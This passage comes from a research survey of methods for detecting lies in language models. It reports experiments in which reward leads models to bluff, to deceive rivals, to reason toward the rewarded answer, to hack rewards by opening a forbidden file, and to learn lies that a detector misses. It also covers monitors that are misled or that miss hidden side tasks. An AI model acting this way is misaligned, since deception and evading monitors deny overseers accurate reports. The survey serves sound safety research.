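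where the two $\mu$ are the average beliefs in the statements the model calls true and false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it calls true. An index near 1 means that its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. An agent that reports success almost regardless of the program would score near 1 whether it was lying or indifferent. A model that denied everything it believed would score 0, as an honest one would, because the index ignores the sign of $r$. The score would also stay near 0 if reward changed the model's beliefs and claims together, so the index can't detect a changed belief.

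### Reasoning toward the rewarded answer

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to reason in writing before answering. In one setting they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In four others they rewarded it for choosing a particular option, such as a payoff now over a larger one later. They had the model write 16 replies to each prompt, then trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. It usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds.

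At test time, Howe and Carroll added a "constitution", a set of written principles opposed to the behavior they had rewarded. The constitution was not used in training, so the models had never been rewarded for misreading it. Yet over the ten rounds, they followed the principles less often and wrote more strained arguments that they were following them. Told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, one model chose the immediate payoff, arguing that it might not need the later one in a year. Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

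Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and motivated reasoning grew over training in all five settings. As a check, one of the researchers rated 50 examples from a late round, matching Gemini's score in 27 and coming within a point of it in 46. In the four choice settings, Howe and Carroll prompted the model to state which answer it thought correct before it worked through the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. When they removed that step, the models complied more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased.

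They also tested whether the reasoning would mislead a monitor. The original Llama 3 8B judged whether each answer followed the constitution, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. As training went on, it increasingly caught violations from the answer alone but approved the same answers after reading the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake in no more than two of about 60 cases at any stage of training.

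This is good evidence that reward can bias reasoning even when nobody rewards the bias itself, but it doesn't establish what the models believed. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text misreports how the model reached its answer. A biased argument can accurately report a biased process, and the model may believe its conclusion or may be arguing for it without believing it. Sincere belief is plausible because the arguments misled the monitor, which was the same network before training. But that network also recognised the violation when it saw only the answer, so the trained model may still be able to recognise it too. Reading the models' activations might have helped to settle this, but Howe and Carroll did not do so.

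### Is the answer there before the reasoning?

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, read activations, but the bias in their experiments came from hints in the prompt, not from reward. They gave multiple-choice questions to three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's previous turn, or a tag labeled as the correct choice. Each question appeared once per option, with the hint pointing to that option.

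A response counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept its own answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint were then excluded. In the remaining motivated responses, the model argued for the hinted answer as though it had reached that answer independently.

A probe applied to the activations before the model had written any reasoning predicted whether the response would be motivated, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. It distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the complete reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, by a wide margin on the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one on Llama.

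The probe can often predict the biased answer before the reasoning starts, but it may be detecting the model's uncertainty rather than the answer itself. A model that is unsure about a question may be more likely to follow a hint, and the models did switch answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra. If uncertainty explains the result, the reasoning could still decide the answer in each case.

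Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. On one set of questions, probe accuracy at layer 20 of Qwen was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell to near the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 by the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model had rejected it, so this pattern alone is not a sign of rationalisation.

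The probe's success after the reasoning is more relevant to lie detection. The motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted answer, but their activations differ. Some trace of the conflict between the hint and the model's own answer may remain after the reasoning. Similarly, Hollinsworth and colleagues could recover a model's original answer by asking about the answer key. The difference might instead reflect how strained the argument was, in which case it would reveal the bias but not the model's original answer.

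### A model that learned to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used reward alone to make a model assert falsehoods, then checked whether its activations still separated true from false. Their main task is a logic puzzle that gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. Answering "derivable" earns a reward of $b$, even without a valid proof. Answering "underivable" earns $r$, but only if the model also lists everything that does follow and a program accepts the list. When the goal doesn't follow, falsely answering "derivable" therefore still always earns $b$.

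If the model's lists are right with probability $p$, the honest answer earns an average reward of $pr$. The starting model, which had 3 billion parameters, had $p = 0.77$ on the easier puzzles. With $r = 1$, honesty therefore earns more than a bluff worth 0.7 but less than one worth 0.85. No run in which honesty earned more at the start ended in wholesale bluffing. When honesty initially earned slightly less, some runs still stayed honest because the model got better at its lists before bluffing took over. As in the earlier argument about what training finds first, the outcome depended on what the model could already do as well as on which behavior earned the most reward.

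On the easier puzzles, ten of the trained models gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the underivable cases. Bottman and Oblomkov tested these ten with a linear probe they had fitted to the original model and left unchanged. The probe still tended to score derivable puzzles higher than underivable ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But training had raised the scores of the underivable puzzles, so that 55% to 98% of them passed the probe's original cutoff and were classified as derivable.

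Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models stopped reporting the truth but still represented it. The ranking supports this, since a probe that had picked up only the final answer would find little to separate once the models nearly always gave the same answer. The shift in scores is harder to interpret because the original model was almost always honest, so in the data used to build the probe, the truth nearly always matched the answer the model was about to give. The scores may have risen because the probe partly reads the planned answer, or because the models had moved partway toward representing the goals as derivable. Either way, a lie detector that kept its old cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs.

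### When a failed probe misleads

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can fail badly while the truth is still readable. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is rewarded for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Google's Gemma 2 9B learned to answer falsely in every test with a rival.

A probe fitted only on conversations with allies could not learn what "truth" meant, because there the secret value and the rewarded answer are always the same. With rivals they are always opposite. If the probe has learned the rewarded answer, it will rank the true values backwards. For any such probe,

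$$\text{AUROC for the truth} + \text{AUROC for the rewarded answer} = 1.$$

The secret was still present in the last-layer activations with rivals, even though the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006 there. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that training had erased or hidden the secret. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so its better labels may not explain all of the improvement.

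A probe can classify honest answers correctly and still fail on lies. In a version where Llama 3.1 8B followed an instruction to deceive rivals, two probes both classified every honest answer correctly, but on the same lies one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A researcher who refits a truth probe after training, as the comparison in the first table requires, should therefore include the model's false statements as well as its honest ones.

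The result is weaker evidence about belief. The prompt states the secret, so the successful probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried puzzles in which the model had to work out the value, but three attempts to train reliable deception on them with reward failed. When Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations along the recovered direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Like the skin responses in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiment, the information may be present without functioning as a belief.

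### Rewarding the lies that a detector misses

No lie detector influenced the reward in these experiments. One did in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), the source of Cundy's results on 65,000 synthetic conversations. In each conversation, the system prompt contains a fact that someone might want to hide, such as an app having shown unsuitable content to children. A user asks about it, and the dataset supplies one truthful and one deceptive reply. Simulated reviewers valued undetected lies at 2, truthful replies at 1, and lies that the detector had flagged at −1.

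If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t,$$

which is more than the truth earns only if $t$ is below one third. One might expect a detector that catches half of all lies to be enough. It wasn't. After reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, 93% of a model's replies were deceptive. The average lie in the dataset would have earned only 0.29, but the model had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, which earned the full 2. The earlier payoff table treated the chance of catching a lie as fixed, and this result shows that training can lower it.

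Cundy and Gleave identify three conditions that favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** With reinforcement learning, deception rose sharply once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of replies were deceptive.
- **Little room to experiment.** When the model learned from fixed pairs of replies instead of trying out its own, it deceived in under 25% of cases at realistic detection rates.
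- **A strong tie to an honest starting model.** Training can penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of replies as undetected lies. With a 90% detector, the penalty mattered much less.

In the 57% case, many of the deceptive replies scored below the cutoff but well above honest ones. A lower cutoff would have caught more of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

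The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether detectors push models toward false beliefs, because the detector always read the original model's activations. A trained model that came to believe its denials would have received the same reward as one that didn't. The fact was in the prompt, so the denials were probably lies, but Cundy and Gleave did not probe the trained models to check.

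### How representations drift during training

A probe can lose accuracy during reinforcement learning even if nobody trains against it. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which training that never used the probe lowered average AUROC on off-domain tests to 0.376 across four models. An average below 0.5 suggests that some probes ranked cases backwards, which does not necessarily mean the models had lost the information. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, a refitted task-specific probe in the same study could still separate cheating code from honest code, while refitted probes for general deception did much worse.

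*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels at which a monitor can still work after training. Applied to truth, the levels would mean roughly the following.

| What still separates true from false | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The original probe | The representation has barely moved |
| A new linear probe on the same layer | It has moved to a different direction |
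| A new nonlinear probe on the same layer | It survives in a form that linear probes can't read |
| A probe on another layer | It is missing from this layer but not from the model |
| A different model that reads the text | Nothing about what the trained model represents |

In their own test, a model had to solve number puzzles and was forbidden to open a file that contained the answer. Within ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, it went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them. When a probe's score counted against the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

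The original probe's balanced accuracy started at 0.98 and ended at 0.57 or at 0.87 to 0.90, depending on how training applied the penalty. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the model still represented whether an action was forbidden, though the information had moved. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a less hopeful result. An ordinary penalty did not stop the model from cheating in most runs, and it also shifted the model's representations in a way that lowered the probe's scores.

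Neither study measured belief in a false statement. But they show that a changed belief is only one of several changes that would be expected to lower a probe's score.

### Evidence that reward had changed a belief

Biased reasoning under reward is well documented, but no experiment here shows that reward alone, without documents asserting a false claim, made a model lastingly represent the claim as true when it had previously represented it as false. The bluffing models come closest because their scores shifted, but even those scores kept the same ranking.

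The experiments may also have covered the cases where a changed belief is least likely. The secret value was in the prompt, and the logic puzzles still rewarded correct proofs, so the models still had access to the truth or a use for it. A changed belief is more likely on questions where the model has no firm view, such as whether its own safeguard is adequate. These cases are hard to test because researchers often don't know the right answer either.

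A better test could start with several hundred obscure claims that the original model reliably rejects. Researchers would reward the model for asserting half of them, without giving it any text that presents them as fact, and leave the other half alone. They would then fit a truth probe on unrelated statements, both honest and dishonest, and check whether its scores for the rewarded claims had risen relative to the rest. They would also give the model decisions in which asserting a claim earns no reward and acting on it leads to a worse outcome.

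Finally, researchers could reward honest answers about a few of the false claims the model had learned to assert. If it immediately answered correctly about the others, it had probably kept the truth about them. If it had to relearn the truth about each one separately, the earlier reward had probably changed more than its answers.

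## What can still detect the deception when the truth is not represented

If a coding agent has come to represent its faulty program as correct, a truth probe can't detect the fault. A reviewer might still notice it in the program. An earlier version of the agent may have represented the program as faulty, and the current version may still do so in a different conversation. The agent's reasoning may show that it settled on a verdict too early, or the verdict may contradict other facts it represents. Its mistakes may mostly be biased in the same direction, or its actions may be inconsistent with what it says. Most of these signs can reveal that a statement is false or biased, but they don't establish that it was a lie.

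### A judge with its own knowledge

In July 2026, 19 teams took part in Aletheia's Quest, a competition to build the best lie detector. The research group EleutherAI led for most of the month and then published an account of what worked. The models tested were Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, some fine-tuned to lie in different styles. EleutherAI's main detector was a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which acted as a judge and read only the conversation.

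The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, dropping any persona, emphasis or hedging. Finally, it judged twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the two options in opposite orders to cancel out any preference for one position. Its instructions were to call a reply deceptive if even one confident claim was false.

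A judge like this mostly checks facts, so it would treat many honest mistakes as lies, which is a serious fault in a lie detector. But it can also flag a falsehood that the suspect represents as true. The table gives AUROCs on the competition's two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's baseline judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
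| EleutherAI's judge | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's judge plus signals from the suspect model | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Even the baseline judge did almost perfectly on Iris, so those lies must have been easy to spot, and Notus is the better test. On Notus, EleutherAI's step-by-step procedure made a large difference, while signals from the suspect model added only a little. EleutherAI thinks judges may have done well because most of the lies contradicted general knowledge. One lie in the practice data, for example, was that hydrogen has atomic number 2.

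EleutherAI also tested how much a judge can infer from its own knowledge. It picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer. The apology is false for the first 60 questions, but its wording doesn't reveal this. Three judges still distinguished the false apologies from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because the questions they could answer tended to be the ones Gemma could answer. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question predicted whether Gemma could, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When EleutherAI compared only questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, the judge did no better than chance.

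This kind of inference fails if training has removed a fact from the suspect but not from the judge, because the judge will then mistake a sincere "I don't know" for a lie. In EleutherAI's controls, judges also did no better than chance on denials about the suspect itself, where they had no outside fact to check. For example, a judge that read only the denial "I do not" couldn't tell whether a model favours one cloud provider.

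A reliable judge may not exist for difficult subjects. Cooney and colleagues asked a model without safety refusals to check the answer key of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The model rated the key wrong or the question ambiguous in about 30% of cases, and manual checks suggested a similar rate. In a set of answers based on this test, the model's answer differed from the key for 34% of those labeled as lies. EleutherAI expects the same difficulty when the model being tested is more capable than the judge. A judge that checks claims can also miss a report that misleads by leaving something out. For the coding agent, running the program on new inputs would be a better check than asking another model.

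### The same model in another context

A model that doesn't represent the truth while it speaks may still represent it in another conversation. Neutral elicitation is the simplest way to find out. Hollinsworth and colleagues require the neutral prompt to differ from the original only enough to remove the pressure, and to contain no other incentive to answer falsely. If the original prompt tells a model to protect a company's reputation and also promises it a reward for sales, the neutral prompt must leave out both.

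Researchers can also change who seems to have made the statement. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) showed Chinese models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were correct. In a variant, it fine-tuned a model to be more honest and had that model assess the original model's answers. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B was very good at judging its own conversations when they seemed to be another model's, but the method didn't carry over to Gemma or Nemotron. The method may therefore fail because a model is a poor judge, not because it lacks the knowledge.

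*Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a separate honest character to the model. The character is a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model writes its normal answer. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a special token then reopens the model's turn and the extra weights switch on. The honest character writes a private review of the answer and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

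The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic's researchers had designed to hide an objective and resist auditing. The honest character detected the model's reward hacking with 96% accuracy, against 0% for the baseline. The result held when the character's training included no examples of reward hacking.

Llama 3.3 70B's answers about itself are unreliable, so a confession from it needs supporting evidence. Cooney and colleagues put yes/no questions to a Llama organism whose hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but so did the ordinary Llama. It answered no when asked whether it had been trained to exploit reward models, and yes when asked whether it had a secret plan to take over the world, which it didn't have. The honest character's reviews are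 much better evidence than a bare "yes" because they often mentioned particular biases that the researchers had made up, which a model merely prone to confess could hardly have guessed.

A reminder can also help. For the model organism that fails maths in English, an example of the hidden behaviour was enough of a reminder to help. But how the model is asked can create the belief that the question is meant to reveal. Cooney and colleagues consider it fairly safe to begin the model's reply with "The answer is", but not to supply part of the answer. Retraining a model to undo its secrecy can also create the belief if the new data mention the secret.

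None of this works if training has changed the belief in every context. An auditor may also choose the wrong context, for instance by questioning the Bird Labs organism only as a free user.

### An earlier version of the model

When training has changed a belief everywhere, the model's earlier weights may still hold the old one. A developer can score a list of statements with a truth probe before training, then score the same list again afterwards. The list should include falsehoods that would benefit the model or its developer if people believed them, and control falsehoods that are similar in subject and plausibility but would benefit nobody. The scores use the same calibrated scale as the role-play experiments, from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

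Suppose the developer gets these averages:

| Statements | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 self-serving falsehoods | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 100 control falsehoods | 0.22 | 0.27 | +0.05 |

The useful number is the difference between the two changes:

$$D = (0.50 - 0.20) - (0.27 - 0.22) = 0.25 .$$

The rise in the controls estimates how much training raised the scores of falsehoods in general, for instance by making the probe less accurate. The remaining 0.25 is specific to the self-serving statements. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.4 across statements, the standard error of $D$ is $0.4\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100} \approx 0.057$. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.14 to 0.36, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

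The self-serving falsehoods average only halfway between false and true, so this result doesn't show that the model now believes them. All 100 might have moved a little, or about 38 might have moved all the way to 1 while the others stayed where they were. The developer would have to look at individual statements to tell which happened.

The cause is also uncertain. Reward might have raised the scores, but so might flattering documents in the training data. And if the model repeated the self-serving statements thousands of times during training, the probe might be responding to their familiarity. A second set of controls could test this with falsehoods that the model repeated just as often but that benefit nobody.

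The closest real result comes from Sturgeon and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, in which Llama's scores rose for statements about atrocities but hardly at all for ordinary falsehoods. Qwen 3 8B's scores rose less on the same subjects (0.15, against 0.28 for Llama). The pattern also appeared in another Qwen model trained on insecure code instead of medical advice, so it doesn't depend on one dataset.

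The developer also has to choose between keeping the old probe and fitting a new one. An old probe can misclassify statements if the model's truth direction has rotated, but fitting a new one can produce differences that don't reflect a change in the model. When Jayabahu gave the same Llama model 14 different system prompts, probes fitted separately for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the lies to rivals, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. The separate probes made it look as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth, when most of the variation came from the fitting. A developer should try both and be cautious if the results disagree.

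The comparison covers only the statements on the list, and it can't reveal a falsehood that the earlier version already treated as true. Outside auditors often can't run it because they don't have the earlier weights.

### How the model reached its conclusion

In motivated reasoning, a model may reach its conclusion before its reasons, but a model that knows the capital of France also has its answer before it writes any reasoning. The difference is whether the model would have reached the same conclusion without the motive.

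Mirtaheri and Belkin could check this because the motive they studied was a hint in the prompt, which they could remove. Their probe detected hint-driven answers both before and after the model's reasoning. It scores a new activation by its similarity to labeled examples, then computes which directions in activation space affect the score most, gives those directions more weight, and repeats the process ten times.

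The coding agent is a harder case because its motive comes from training, so researchers can't remove it by editing the prompt. They could instead show the agent the same program twice, once as its own work and once as another developer's. If it approved the program only when told the program was its own, they could label that approval as motivated and train a probe on many such cases. This wouldn't work if reward had made the agent equally lenient toward everyone's programs.

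It also wouldn't work once the belief was established. An agent that represents its programs as sound can reason fairly from that assumption, so there may be no biased step to find. The same applies to a model that learned a falsehood from documents. It is unclear how well Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe would work on motives subtler than an explicit hint.

### Fit with the model's other knowledge

A false belief that a model acquired for one purpose may conflict with the rest of what it knows. Suppose a model says that a filter stops 99% of attacks. In a separate conversation, researchers could ask it how many of 1,000 attacks are likely to get past the filter. An answer consistent with the first claim would be about 10. If the model says 150 and recommends hiring staff to deal with them, it is using an estimate closer to 85%.

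This test should expose many conditioned responses, because a cue can trigger one sentence without affecting the model's other estimates. It can also expose implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge. For example, the model trained on a false law of gravity could still find the error in a text that stated that law. The test is less useful for a claim with few consequences, such as which company made the model, or for a claim that came with a coherent account of a world in which it is true.

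Researchers can also challenge a claim directly and see whether the model withdraws it. If half of a model's claims are false, and it withdraws a share $w_F$ of the false ones and $w_T$ of the true ones, then the probability that a withdrawn claim is false is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{withdrawn}) = \frac{w_F}{w_F + w_T} .$$

Sturgeon and colleagues' figures for Llama suggest that whether a claim the model fails to defend is likely to be false depends on how the model was trained. After persona fine-tuning, it failed to defend 85.8% of the era's false beliefs and 35.1% of its true ones. If true and false claims were equally common, a claim it failed to defend would be false with probability $0.858/(0.858+0.351) = 0.71$. After training on bad medical advice, it failed to defend 44% of the falsehoods and 65% of ordinary truths. The same calculation gives 0.40, so this model's failure to defend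 a claim would be slight evidence that the claim is true.

Comparing similar falsehoods may be more informative. After character training, Llama defended 62.3% of the era's false beliefs but only 13.5% of matched falsehoods that the era rejected. An investigator who found such a gap would know that the model was committed to particular falsehoods, not just resistant to correction in general. The investigator couldn't tell from the gap whether that commitment came from a role, documents or reward.

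### Which way the mistakes fall

Honest mistakes shouldn't systematically favour the speaker. If most of a model's errors benefit the model or its developer, something may be biasing the errors, even if the model believes what it says.

To test this, researchers need questions with known answers, on which a mistake could go either way. Suppose a coding agent reports on several hundred finished tasks and gets 60 of them wrong. In 45 cases it describes a failure as a success, and in 15 it describes a success as a failure. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the number of favourable errors $X$ would follow a binomial distribution, and

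$$P(X \ge 45) = \sum_{k=45}^{60} \binom{60}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 0.00007,$$

or about 1 in 15,000. With an even split, 15 unfavourable errors would lead us to expect about 15 favourable ones, so roughly 30 of the 45 need another explanation.

A reviewer's mistakes can be mostly favourable for several innocent reasons. Overlooking a fault is easier than imagining one, so even an honest reviewer will more often be too generous than too harsh. If most of the tasks failed, there were also more chances to mistake a failure for a success. And the training data may be biased, for example because people write about the bugs they have fixed more often than about those they haven't.

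The researchers could measure these effects with a control group in which the agent reviews other agents' work of the same difficulty and with the same share of failures. If 65% of its errors there are favourable, the probability of 45 or more favourable errors out of 60 rises to 6.6%. The unexplained excess falls from about 30 errors to 17, because with 15 unfavourable errors we would now expect $15 \times 0.65/0.35 \approx 28$ favourable ones.

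Errors may also share causes. If the 60 errors came from 12 misunderstandings, each producing five errors in the same direction, the result should be counted as 9 favourable misunderstandings out of 12. If each misunderstanding were equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, the chance of at least 9 favourable ones would be 7.3%.

Research on self-preference shows how much controls matter. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models overwhelmingly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. It also notes that a model may prefer its own writing only because it writes in a style it likes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) examined 37,448 comparisons judged by models. Only 10.4% of the apparent bias toward their own answers exceeded a control-group baseline, and the rest could have come from poor judging in general.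 Neither study measured false statements, so they support the use of controls more than the test itself.

The test works only over many cases. It can't identify which of the 45 favourable reports were biased, and it would miss a model that was accurate about everything except one important safeguard. Detecting a small bias also requires a lot of data. If 55% of a model's errors favour it, when an honest model's errors would split evenly, researchers need about 600 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level.

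### What the model does

A developer can also check the model's behavior without settling what it believes, which is enough for what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope. If a model steers customers toward one cloud provider, its recommendations will show this whether or not it represents that it does this. Researchers can change one detail at a time, such as the customer's tier, and measure how the recommendations change.

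Hollinsworth and colleagues tested monitors on agents that used software tools to carry out tasks. In some runs, the agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task, such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. A monitoring model read the agent's visible actions, without its reasoning or system prompt, and rated how suspicious each step was. The best of these monitors had an AUROC of 0.977 on one collection of tasks, SHADE-Arena, and 0.976 on another, BashArena.

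The best probes did slightly better, at 0.987 and 0.980. The gap was much larger at a 1% false alarm rate on the biggest Qwen3.5 model, where a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken once the side task had begun. But the agents' instructions described the side task, so the agents very probably represented what they were doing. The text monitors don't rely on that representation, so their results are a better guide to what a developer could still catch if an agent lacked it.

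Some monitors failed because of a safety filter. When Claude Opus 5.5 was the monitor, its provider's filter blocked about half of one agent's harmful steps and about 5% of its harmless ones. Counting blocked steps as unsuspicious reduced the AUROC to chance or below, so a developer would do better to treat a block as a warning.

Misconduct can also be spread across actions that each look harmless. In a scenario about allocating money to charities, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the side task in 24 of 25 runs, but the model that labelled individual steps marked a step as clearly serving it in only 4 runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out an airline scenario because its side task concerned the proportion of bookings over a whole run. Investigators have to count outcomes to catch this behaviour, as they do with one-sided errors. Good conduct in tests is reassuring only about similar situations,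 which may not include the rare one in which a model would act on a hidden aim.

### Comparing the methods

In the table below, E marks an entry that rests on at least one experiment, and A marks one that rests only on argument. Few of the experiments established that the truth was missing from the model's activations, so an E entry is often only indirect evidence about cases where it is missing. The persona column concerns characters whose false beliefs the model represents as true. Results from von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a better truth probe may be enough to detect the deception for openly assigned roles and well-known facts.

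| Where to look | Persona | Trained-in belief | Conditioned response | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's own knowledge | Catches falsehoods the judge can check (A) | Works if the judge doesn't share the belief (A) | Catches false facts but not false denials about the model itself (E) | Works, but a biased argument can mislead a weak judge (E) |
| Another context | Works if the new context ends the role (E) | Fails if the belief holds in every context (E) | A reminder or an honest reviewer may help (E) | Works if researchers can remove the motive (E) |
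| An earlier version | Shows how far a trained character shifts truth scores (E) | Shows which falsehoods have gained (E) | Probably shows little change (A) | Could show a changed belief but not biased reasoning (A) |
| How the belief formed | Unlikely to help (A) | Unlikely to help, since the reasoning may be fair (A) | Might show that a cue fixed the answer (A) | Detects answers that a hint has changed (E) |
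| Fit with other knowledge | Exposes shallow roles better than deep ones (E) | Exposes some claims that contradict basic knowledge (E) | Works if other tasks depend on the fact (A) | Works if other choices depend on the conclusion (A) |
| Pattern of errors | Works if the character's errors favour one side (A) | Works if the false beliefs favour one side (A) | Works over many cases (A) | Works over many cases, with controls (A) |
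| Conduct | Works only if the test brings out the persona (E) | Works if the belief leads to visible misconduct (A) | Works whether or not the model represents its habit (A) | Works if the bias affects what the model does (A) |
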